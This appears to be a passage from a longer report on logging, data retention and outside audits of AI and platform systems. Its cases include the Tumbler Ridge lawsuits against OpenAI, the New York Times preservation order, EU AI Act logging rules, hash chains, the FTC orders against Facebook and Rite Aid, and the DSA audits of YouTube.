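Altman apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge in April 2026 for not alerting the police. Later that month, the families of seven victims sued him and OpenAI in California. Eby blamed OpenAI for the 30 lawsuits filed in September, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then filed its own suit. Niki Sharma, its attorney general, complained that OpenAI had refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

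By November there were 41 suits, and OpenAI had asked the judge to dismiss them all. According to Infobae, the company argues that the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with chatbots, and that it had no duty to warn the police. California law can require psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient threatens, but OpenAI's lawyers replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. They added that none of Van Rootselaar's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. That would help explain why reviewers saw no imminent attack, but OpenAI's newer criteria are meant to cover cases in which the user doesn't name a target.

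Both sides' arguments depend on logs that the public can't read. OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the cases because the witnesses are in British Columbia. The province answered that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the records of OpenAI's internal review, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). OpenAI has also asked the court to keep the full chat history sealed, arguing that publishing it could harm the police investigation. The province and the school district objected that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. The judge has scheduled a hearing for 17 December 2026 on where the cases belong and on a request by *The Wall Street Journal*'s publisher to open the records.

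British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also been unable to get documents from OpenAI. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the commissioner's office asked OpenAI in February for its policies and for details of Van Rootselaar's interactions with its applications. When the company did not comply, the office opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI in September to produce the information. The investigation covers how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers and whether those answers could influence a user's behaviour. In October the office announced that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

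## The court order to keep ChatGPT's logs

In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. The court did this to preserve evidence of copyright infringement, not for safety reasons. People who investigate faulty answers, misuse or a shooting also rely on these logs, and they can examine only what the company has kept. But any conversation it keeps may leak, end up in a lawsuit or be misused by staff.

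### What OpenAI had to keep

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers claimed that OpenAI had trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes gave users copies of them. ChatGPT's logs could show how often that happened.

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. In January 2025 she asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May she still had no clear answer, and the publishers had told her that a significant number of chats had been deleted. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even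 if a privacy law required the deletion.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. Her second order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, issued three days after the first, left the duty to keep the logs in place and repeated a hypothetical example she had given in January. In it, a ChatGPT user finds a way around the newspaper's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete all his chats. If many users did the same, the best evidence would be deleted first.

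According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as the API, through which developers build OpenAI's models into their own products. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or business customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose messages OpenAI never stores. A large company could therefore keep its conversations out of the order in a way that private users could not, even by deleting their chats. OpenAI put the extra data in a separate system open only to a small legal and security team.

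### Whether deleted chats are different

In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had no evidence that anyone deleted chats to hide copying. It said it already kept tens of billions of conversations, more than enough for a representative sample, and that by the publishers' own estimate at least 99.994% of the data they wanted was irrelevant to their claims. It also said users had trusted it with information about their finances, illnesses and business secrets on the understanding that they could delete their chats. OpenAI argued that API customers were even less likely to have deleted logs to hide copying, because they can't ask it to delete particular logs.

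OpenAI also disputed that ordinary users could get the articles. It complained that the publishers' experts had resorted to absurd tactics, such as threatening to murder a kitten and start a thermonuclear war unless the model completed an article word for word.

The argument about tens of billions of conversations is weaker than it sounds, because a large sample can't correct for missing data. Suppose that users delete 10% of their chats, and that copied articles appear in one in a million of the chats they keep and ten in a million of those they delete. The true rate per million is

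0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.

A sample of 20 million kept chats would contain about 20 copies, while a same-size sample of all chats would contain about 38. Sampling 200 million kept chats would make the estimate more precise, but it would still understate the rate across all chats.

But if deleted chats resemble kept ones, the order did not help the publishers. Finding out requires comparing the two, so someone has to keep the deleted chats for a while. That is a good reason for a short order, but not for an indefinite one. Wang asked both sides how to make the comparison and endorsed OpenAI's plan. The sampling order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* called for simple random samples of US users' preserved chats from 14 April to 14 May 2025.

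Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their data because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This inference justified keeping the evidence, but nobody had yet tested whether it was true.

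The two sides later agreed to end the duty as of 26 September, and the court approved their agreement on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to continue preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains named by the publishers, most of them news sites. Preserving logs only for selected accounts is much narrower, but it works only if investigators already know whom to suspect.

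### The dispute over 20 million conversations

By the time the order ended, the publishers were also asking for a sample of 20 million conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), OpenAI drew the sample at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business, education and API customers. The sample therefore includes no conversations from the period when the preservation order was in force.

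OpenAI wanted to search the sample of 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) described handing over the full sample as one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a US federal court had ever approved. According to the memorandum, the publishers accepted that only 200 to 1,200 of the conversations (0.001% to 0.006%) might be relevant.

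Stein nevertheless ordered the full handover on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. He found that Wang had given enough weight to privacy. Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) calls the smaller set OpenAI had offered "cherry-picked". Even if OpenAI had searched honestly, the publishers could not have checked what the search missed. An auditor who receives only records selected by the company has the same problem.

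Wang required OpenAI to anonymise the conversations first, but removing names does not always hide people's identities. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters from *The New York Times* soon identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. People tell chatbots more than they tell search engines. However, the publishers received the ChatGPT logs under court restrictions, whereas anyone could download AOL's.

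In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these came from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. Logs from after the filter would provide little evidence of how often the earlier system had copied those works.

PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief in which OpenAI claimed that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats. That is about one in 830,000, a rate that would produce about 24,000 copies across 20 billion conversations. A random sample of 20,000 chats would probably have contained none, so finding events this rare requires a very large log. If the expert found every copy, chance alone could have put the count between about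 15 and 36. But OpenAI commissioned the count, and the total depends on how much text has to match before an output is considered verbatim.

The two sides also disagree about whether the logs are complete. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had destroyed millions of chat histories and hidden its ability to search for their articles. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to Crane-Newman, in *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI*. A Russian report by Darth Sahara (2026), *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, says the publishers also accuse OpenAI of concealing samples of tens of millions of chats for two years and making the data it handed over unfit for analysis.

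Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, reports that the sanctions could stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence. The company denied in August that it had broken the preservation order. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that on 2 November the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether they could win without a trial.

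### How long providers keep conversations

Outside a lawsuit, the provider's policy and the user's settings determine how long a conversation is stored. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published the retention periods below in 2025.

| Service | Normal retention | Shorter option |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary Chat, which OpenAI removes within 30 days |
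| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrator decides; up to 30 days after deletion | The administrator can choose a shorter period |
| OpenAI API | 30 days | Zero retention by agreement |
| Claude for consumers | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training on it | None; zero retention is for approved business customers |
| Gemini app | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read | 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity |

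These periods have exceptions. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat longer for legal or security reasons, and Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its checks flag it as a violation. Without such exceptions, users could erase evidence of misuse by deleting their chats.

Zero retention protects users best, since nobody can steal or demand a conversation that the company hasn't kept. But the company can then check messages only while processing them. Engineers can't examine a bad answer after a complaint, and a search like Clio's has no conversations to group. Even with stored conversations, Anthropic's engineers struggled to examine bad answers in August 2025 because privacy controls restricted their access.

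A short retention period also makes cases that develop over months hard to investigate. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. If the company had deleted that account's history after six months, nobody could now examine what its reviewers had read.

The law offers little guidance on how to balance these interests. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that monitoring each request to a model directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring its training, and that the law on monitoring requests lags behind the technology.

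### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act does require logs, but only for what it calls high-risk systems. Four of its articles matter here:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor how it works in use.
- Article 19 makes the provider, usually the company that developed the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
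- Article 26 puts the same six-month minimum on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for the logs under its own control.
- Article 72 makes the provider collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, following a written plan.

The Act lets providers decide most of what a log contains. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not require companies to store whole conversations.

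A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, or if its intended use is on a list in the Act. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) gives biometric identification, education, migration and recruitment as examples from that list. The list also includes credit scoring. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it only performs a narrow procedural task and does not profile people.

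Most consumer chatbots fall outside the Act's logging rules because their makers offer them for general use. A chatbot that answers a question about ibuprofen must make clear that it is a machine, but the Act doesn't require a log of the answer. If a company sells the same model as a tool for ranking job applicants, the logging rules apply to that tool. Because the rules depend on intended use, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may have lighter duties than a recruitment program with fifty users.

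Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank on a recruitment system built on another company's language model. The developer of such a system is responsible for complying with the Act, but depends on the model's supplier for technical information. If the supplier changes the model without telling anyone, the developer's log can't record the new version.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that these dates were postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

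By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets an organisation keep data that identifies a person only for as long as the purpose for holding it requires. It doesn't set a number of months, so the organisation has to justify the period it chooses. The AI Act's six-month period is a minimum, and the Act allows data protection law to set a different rule.

A company can reduce the conflict by recording less. A hiring tool's log might keep the model version, the applicant's score and the reviewer's decision for two years, but the text of the application for only six months. Replacing the applicant's name with a number is sensible, but the GDPR still treats the record as personal data if someone can link it back to her. If she complains in the second year, the company will still have her score of 41 out of 100, but not the application text that the tool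 scored.

### How a hash chain reveals tampering

A log also has to be trustworthy. Its owner often has the most to lose from its contents and can edit or delete entries, but a hash chain makes such changes detectable.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and a small change to the text gives a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry together with the fingerprint before it:

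hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. A common choice for H is SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints.

In a toy version that is easier to check by hand, a log records only the score that a violence classifier gave to each of three messages. To compute each new fingerprint, the logging system multiplies the previous one by 31, adds the score, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from an agreed number, 500.

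| Entry | Score | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 500 | 31 × 500 + 12 = 15,512 | 557 |
| 2 | 91 | 557 | 31 × 557 + 91 = 17,358 | 409 |
| 3 | 8 | 409 | 31 × 409 + 8 = 12,687 | 723 |

After an attack, an employee changes the second score from 91 to 19 so that the message no longer looks alarming. An auditor recalculates the chain. The first entry still gives 557, but the second now gives 31 × 557 + 19 = 17,286, which leaves a remainder of 337. The log has 409, so the check fails at the altered entry.

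The employee could replace 409 with 337, but then the third entry would fail the check. 31 × 337 + 8 is 10,455, which leaves a remainder of 485, and the log has 723. To hide the change, she would have to recalculate every fingerprint from the second entry to the end.

The toy function is too weak for real use. A score of 1,088, for example, would give the same fingerprint as 91. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that have the same fingerprint.

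The chain doesn't stop the log's owner from rebuilding it. If the company runs the software, it can change 91 to 19, replace the old fingerprints with 337 and 485, and present a log that passes every check. It can also cut off the last hundred entries, since the remaining ones still form a valid chain. To guard against this, the company can leave the latest fingerprint with someone outside it, such as an auditor or a court. If the auditor has held 723 since the day of the third entry, a log that ends in 485 can't be the original. From 1995, a company called Surety did this publicly by printing fingerprints of its customers' records in the classified notices of *The New York Times*.

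Lodging a fingerprint protects only the entries made before it. A company that lodges one every midnight can still rewrite the day's entries before then without leaving a trace.

A chain also can't show that an event never entered the log. If the software doesn't record the second message, the chain runs from the first to the third without a gap. An investigator can find the omission only by comparing the log with an independent record, such as a user's screenshot or a network provider's count of requests. A chain can prove that nobody has changed a classifier's score, but not that the score was right.

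A simple hash chain also conflicts with the right to delete. If OpenAI chained the text of every ChatGPT conversation, deleting one at a user's request would leave an entry that nobody could check. A better design keeps the text elsewhere and puts only its fingerprint in the chain. The company can then delete the text, and the auditor can still check the chain. Someone who suspects what a short message said may still be able to confirm it by calculating the fingerprint of their guess and comparing the two. To prevent this, the software adds a long random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and deletes the number along with the text.

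With such a chain and a fingerprint stored outside OpenAI, the publishers could have counted how many of the recorded conversations the company had since deleted, but they could not have learned whether any of those conversations contained an article.

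## Facebook's and Rite Aid's orders from the US Federal Trade Commission

An auditor can use a hash chain to check that nobody has altered a log, but must still decide which records to examine and whose statements to trust. In April 2017 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working. Facebook had known for 16 months that a researcher had passed data about tens of millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Although PwC wasn't auditing an AI system, the case is useful because later events revealed what the audit had missed. Audits of AI products can rarely be checked this way yet.

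The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had required the assessment. Companies that settle with the FTC often accept a consent order, which binds them for up to 20 years and may require regular inspections by an outside firm. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, was under such an order when its face recognition system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters.

### PwC's opinion on Facebook

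Facebook's 2012 order settled allegations that the company had shared users' information without their permission. According to the U.S. District Court in *US v. Facebook*, the order required a privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address the risks of new and existing products. An outside assessor had to report on the programme every two years.

In its cover letter to the first assessment, Facebook (2013) told the FTC that the assessor had spent fifteen weeks at its headquarters and held more than 65 meetings. In a later letter, Facebook (2015) described the programme as nine "assertions" supported by 61 controls. An assertion is a statement by management about what the programme achieves, and a control is a procedure meant to make that statement true, such as privacy training for new employees.

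PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Facebook's Privacy Program* (2017), which covered the two years to 11 February 2017, found the controls effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" of users' privacy. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes the full opinion, which ends with the qualification "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", so PwC was judging the programme as Facebook had described it.

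### What Facebook already knew

The fullest account of what Facebook knew is in a complaint by the SEC (2019), the US financial regulator, which accused the company of misleading investors. Facebook paid $100 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegations (Hunton, *Facebook to Settle with SEC for $100 Million*).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2014 to May 2015 | A researcher collects data through a personality quiz on Facebook and passes it to Cambridge Analytica |
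| September 2015 | Facebook's political advertising staff ask for an investigation into whether Cambridge Analytica is copying user data |
| December 2015 | *The Guardian* reports on the quiz; the researcher and Cambridge Analytica admit to Facebook that he handed over personality scores |
| June 2016 | The researcher tells Facebook that he also handed over names, birthdays, locations and "likes" |
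| April 2017 | Cambridge Analytica certifies that it has deleted the data; PwC completes its report |
| March 2018 | Facebook publicly acknowledges that it learned of the violation in 2015 |

About 270,000 people took the quiz. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about a user's friends, so the researcher obtained data on about 30 million Americans, or roughly 110 per quiz taker. EPIC (2018), the privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report, puts the total number of affected users at 87 million.

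Facebook's rules allowed the researcher to collect the data but not to sell it. The sale took place outside Facebook's systems, so the company's logs could show that a small app had collected a great deal of data, but not where the data went next. According to the SEC, more than 30 Facebook employees knew about the sale, including senior managers in the legal and privacy groups, so PwC would not have needed to find it in a log.

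MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* pointed out that outsiders didn't know whether Facebook had told PwC about the loss of data on tens of millions of people. Either Facebook hadn't, and PwC's opinion depended on the honesty of the company it was assessing, or it had, and PwC didn't consider the loss serious enough to change its opinion. The redacted report doesn't show which of these happened.

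### How management's statements shaped the assessment

*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains why assessments of this kind tend to miss such problems. Google and Facebook both chose a form of audit called an attestation, in which the auditor looks for evidence that a set of statements made by management is true. Management also chooses the criteria. Gray quotes a security expert who compares this to an athlete designing his own high-jump bar and then clearing it. By contrast, auditors of recommender systems in the European Union work from duties set by law.

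PwC tested whether Facebook's staff carried out the controls, rather than taking the company's word for it. But a company can carry out a control correctly without protecting anyone. If one control had required staff to investigate reports of developers misusing data, Facebook's handling of the Cambridge Analytica case would have passed the test. An employee contacted both parties on the day of the newspaper report, established that they had broken the rules, and told them to delete the data. Cambridge Analytica then said that it had done so.

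An auditor checking whether the data was safe would have asked for proof of deletion. The researcher's admission in June 2016 gave good reason to ask, because it contradicted what he and Cambridge Analytica had told Facebook six months earlier.

Gray also found no sign that Google or Facebook had mapped where users' data went, which is usually a central part of a privacy audit. Such a map would have shown data about users' friends going from Facebook to thousands of outside developers, whose promises were Facebook's only safeguard once the data left. She was working from redacted reports, so the companies may have had maps that the public couldn't see.

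PwC's communication with the regulator also went through Facebook. In June 2015, the FTC asked how far the assessment had covered companies that Facebook had recently bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC. PwC added that it had read Facebook's reply and found it consistent with PwC's understanding. The two firms answered a similar question in the same way in 2017.

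### The assessor under the 2019 order

In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion over its privacy practices and announced a stricter order. The table compares the order's main changes with the weaknesses of the earlier assessments. Its sources are an FTC press release (2019), an FTC fact sheet and a law firm's summary, Hunton's *FTC Announces Record-Breaking Facebook Settlement Order*.

| Weakness of the earlier assessments | Rule in the 2019 order |
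|---|---|
| PwC's opinion rested on management's assertions | The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely mainly on what management says |
| PwC dealt with the FTC through Facebook's managers | Only the FTC and an independent committee of Facebook's board can approve or remove the assessor, who also meets the committee in private |
| Facebook may not have told PwC about Cambridge Analytica | Facebook must give the assessor all relevant privacy information and may not mislead them |
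| Facebook took 27 months to acknowledge the violation publicly | Facebook must report incidents affecting 500 or more users to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days |

The last rule might have made the most difference. If it had applied in December 2015 and covered misuse by developers, Facebook would have had to tell PwC about Cambridge Analytica by mid-January 2016, 15 months before PwC gave its opinion. In a statement on the settlement, the FTC (2019) said Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, would also have to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complied with the order, and could face criminal penalties for certifying this falsely.

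The consultancy Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order, covering the six months from October 2020. Its report ran to more than 230 pages and, Facebook (2021) told the FTC, found the redesigned programme "appropriately comprehensive". Protiviti was more critical than PwC had been. According to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*, it concluded that "substantial additional work is required". The new rules may have made the assessor more willing to criticise, but a six-month-old programme was also likely to have more gaps than an established one.

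Facebook still had some control over how the findings reached the regulator. Protiviti (2021) addressed its report to the company's chief privacy officer, with a copy to the board committee, and the FTC received it with a nine-page letter giving Facebook's interpretation. The public learned much less from the published version, as MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes.

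In May 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's critical findings when it accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the order, and proposed stricter terms. Meta (2024) replied that it had "more than satisfied" every requirement for its privacy programme. PwC's 2017 opinion, by contrast, would have helped Facebook in such a dispute.

### Rite Aid's false matches

Rite Aid used face recognition in some shops between 2012 and 2020, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. The details come from a complaint that the FTC (2023) filed in December 2023. Rite Aid disputed the allegations about face recognition but agreed to settle.

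Rite Aid kept a database of at least tens of thousands of people it suspected of theft or other wrongdoing. Cameras photographed customers as they came in, and software compared each face with the database and gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score was above a threshold, employees received an alert on their phones, usually without the score. For most people in the database, Rite Aid told employees to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

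Rite Aid employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020. In the same period, more than 5,000 alerts came from shops over 100 miles from the one that had added the suspect's photo. One photo produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 shops across the country. Employees called the police about a Black woman and asked her to leave after the system matched her to a photo of "a white lady with blonde hair". They also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

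The size of the database made false matches more likely. Suppose that the software wrongly matches two faces only once in 10 million comparisons, and that it compares each customer with 20,000 photos. The chance of a false alert for an innocent customer is then about

20,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.2%.

A shop with 1,000 customers a day would get two false alerts a day. If it compared customers with only 200 photos of local suspects, it would get about one false alert every 50 days. Rite Aid instead trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and many of the photos they added were blurred or badly lit.

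Rite Aid could have discovered the problem before most of its shops had the system. It began with a pilot in a few shops, which resembled a canary release, but it didn't measure how often the alerts were wrong. Its first supplier disclaimed responsibility for misidentification in the contract. When Rite Aid changed suppliers, it again didn't ask for evidence of accuracy.

### Why Rite Aid could not calculate an error rate

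The first system had no way to record what happened after an alert. The second let employees mark an alert as a "bad match" or note that they had asked the customer to leave. Company policy required employees to record an outcome for every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they recorded none for about two thirds of them.

Those gaps make the true share of false alerts almost impossible to determine. If r is the share of alerts with a recorded outcome and b is the share of those that were false, the share of all alerts that were false lies between

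r × b and r × b + (1 − r).

Rite Aid recorded the outcomes of about a third of its alerts. If, say, 30% of those alerts were false, between 10% and 77% of all alerts could have been false. The lower figure assumes that every unrecorded alert was correct, and the higher one that every unrecorded alert was false. The 67-point gap would remain however many alerts the system produced, as long as employees didn't record the outcomes of two thirds of them.

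A small random sample would have been more useful than thousands of haphazard entries. If Rite Aid had chosen 400 alerts at random and reliably identified each customer, it could have estimated the share of false alerts to within about five percentage points. Someone would have had to check identification, because the employees had no training in comparing faces and most database entries had no name. To calculate the false positive rate, Rite Aid would also have needed to know how many innocent customers the cameras had scanned.

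Even without recorded outcomes, Rite Aid could have found many of the errors from the times and places in its alert log. More than 2,000 alerts came so soon after another alert for the same person in a distant city that both were unlikely to be right. One photo, which employees in the Bronx had added in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of the company's total in that period. More than 99% of that photo's alerts came from the Los Angeles area. Counting the alerts for each photo daily and flagging any photo far above the usual number would have identified it.

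Rite Aid could have used the same log to find out who was most at risk of a false alert. Alerts with low confidence scores were more likely to be false, and they were significantly more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. They were also more common when the person in the database had a typically female name. Rite Aid had the scores but did not check whether errors varied by race or sex.

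Facebook had records of the Cambridge Analytica affair, and PwC, its assessor, could have found them with the right questions and full access. Rite Aid's records, however, did not show how often its alerts were wrong, so even an auditor who asked would have had to run a new test to find out.

A 2010 order required Rite Aid to have its information security assessed every two years by outside assessors, who were PwC and later Protiviti. By January 2020 PwC had warned Rite Aid that it was not consistently rechecking the security of suppliers that handled customers' data. Protiviti gave the same warning two years later. The company didn't fix the problem. The 2010 order also didn't require assessors to check whether the cameras identified the right people.

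### The order and Rite Aid's bankruptcy

Under the settlement, Rite Aid had to stop using face recognition for five years, as Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse* (2023) reports. It also had to delete the photos it had collected and any software developed from them. The order set conditions for any other automated biometric surveillance in its shops, and for face recognition if the company resumed it after the ban:

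- Rite Aid had to test a system's accuracy before using it and at least once a year afterwards, in conditions close to those in its shops. The tests had to look for differences by race, sex, age and disability.
- It had to assess in writing how errors might arise, for example from poor photos or cameras.
- It had to tell people when it added them to a database or acted against them because of a match, and to investigate their complaints.
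- If it could not control the risks to customers, it had to shut the system down.
- An outside firm had to assess its information security, and its chief executive had to certify each year that the company was complying.

These rules address most of the failures in the complaint. But the independent assessments covered information security, so Rite Aid itself would have run the accuracy tests. Its employees had already ignored a rule requiring them to record outcomes, so an outside assessor would have been useful for checking whether they followed the new rules.

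The rules for face recognition were never used, because Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left. The company had filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, two months before the settlement, emerged in 2024 and filed again in May 2025. There is therefore no evidence from Rite Aid on whether yearly tests would have prevented more false accusations.

### The FTC's questions to chatbot companies

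In September 2025 the FTC began an inquiry into companion chatbots, particularly their effects on children and teenagers. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test chatbots for harm before release, how they measure and monitor harm afterwards, and how they enforce their own rules, such as age limits. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement. A company that profits from engagement may treat a child's growing attachment to a chatbot as commercial success.

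The inquiry relies on section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC can use this power on companies that are under no consent order, but the process is slow. It sent similar questions to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024.

The answers will be of little use if they only describe procedures, which is what much of Facebook's privacy programme did. A count of harmful conversations with teenagers would also be of little use unless the company recorded how many conversations it checked and how it chose them.

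Even complete answers are statements by management. The companies risk penalties if they lie, but an honest company can still be wrong about its own product, as Anthropic was when its evaluations missed Claude's faults. Checking the answers would require independent tests of the chatbots or access to the logs, which is the argument for outside audits such as California's audits of companion chatbots.

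## The European Union's yearly audits of recommender systems

The European Union already makes the largest online platforms undergo outside audits every year and publish the results. The audits check compliance with the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content, advertising, the protection of minors and recommender systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the DSA on these platforms and can fine a company up to 6% of its global annual revenue. The Commission also investigates platforms itself, so outsiders can compare its findings with the auditors'.

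### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large". Each company chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. To protect the auditor's independence, the DSA bans fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same company. It also excludes firms that, in the previous 12 months, sold the company non-audit services related to the audited matters.

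The Commission's 2024 audit rules (on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) require "reasonable" assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence that the audit has missed no error or omission. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each obligation.

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The company complied |
| Positive with comments | The company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or comments on the company's own benchmarks |
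| Negative | The company did not comply |
| No conclusion | The auditor could not decide, and must explain why |

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion conveys little information. A platform with an independent 6% chance of failing each of 50 obligations would pass all of them only about 4.5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰).

The company then has a month to answer the auditor's recommendations in an implementation report. It can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures. A negative opinion does not itself lead to a penalty, but the Commission can take it into account when supervising the company.

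### How EY audited YouTube

The DSA requires a platform to publish the main parameters of its recommender system (Article 27) and to offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling, such as predicting what a person will watch from their past behaviour (Article 38). The platform must also assess and reduce the risks its service creates, for example to children or elections (Articles 34 and 35).

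EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms, audited YouTube in 2024. Its report describes some of the checks behind its conclusions. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) and *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) quote several of these checks.

| Subject | What EY reported doing | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Main parameters | Compared the system's documentation and code with the parameters YouTube publishes | How much each parameter affects what a given user sees |
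| Users' options | Changed the options and compared the recommendations before and after | How large the effect was and how long it lasted |
| Risk assessment | Inspected YouTube's criteria, thresholds and reasons for scoring each risk | Whether the scores were right |
| Minors | Validated "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube tells minors from adults | The error rate |

The auditors worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard that also provides for staff interviews, observation of procedures and third-party confirmation. As Solarova and colleagues point out, these techniques come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. A recommender system keeps changing as engineers adjust it and it learns from new data, so an auditor also needs a log of the changes. At TikTok, the accounting firm KPMG could not get enough evidence about all the changes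 to the recommender system to determine whether users' options had worked throughout the audit period.

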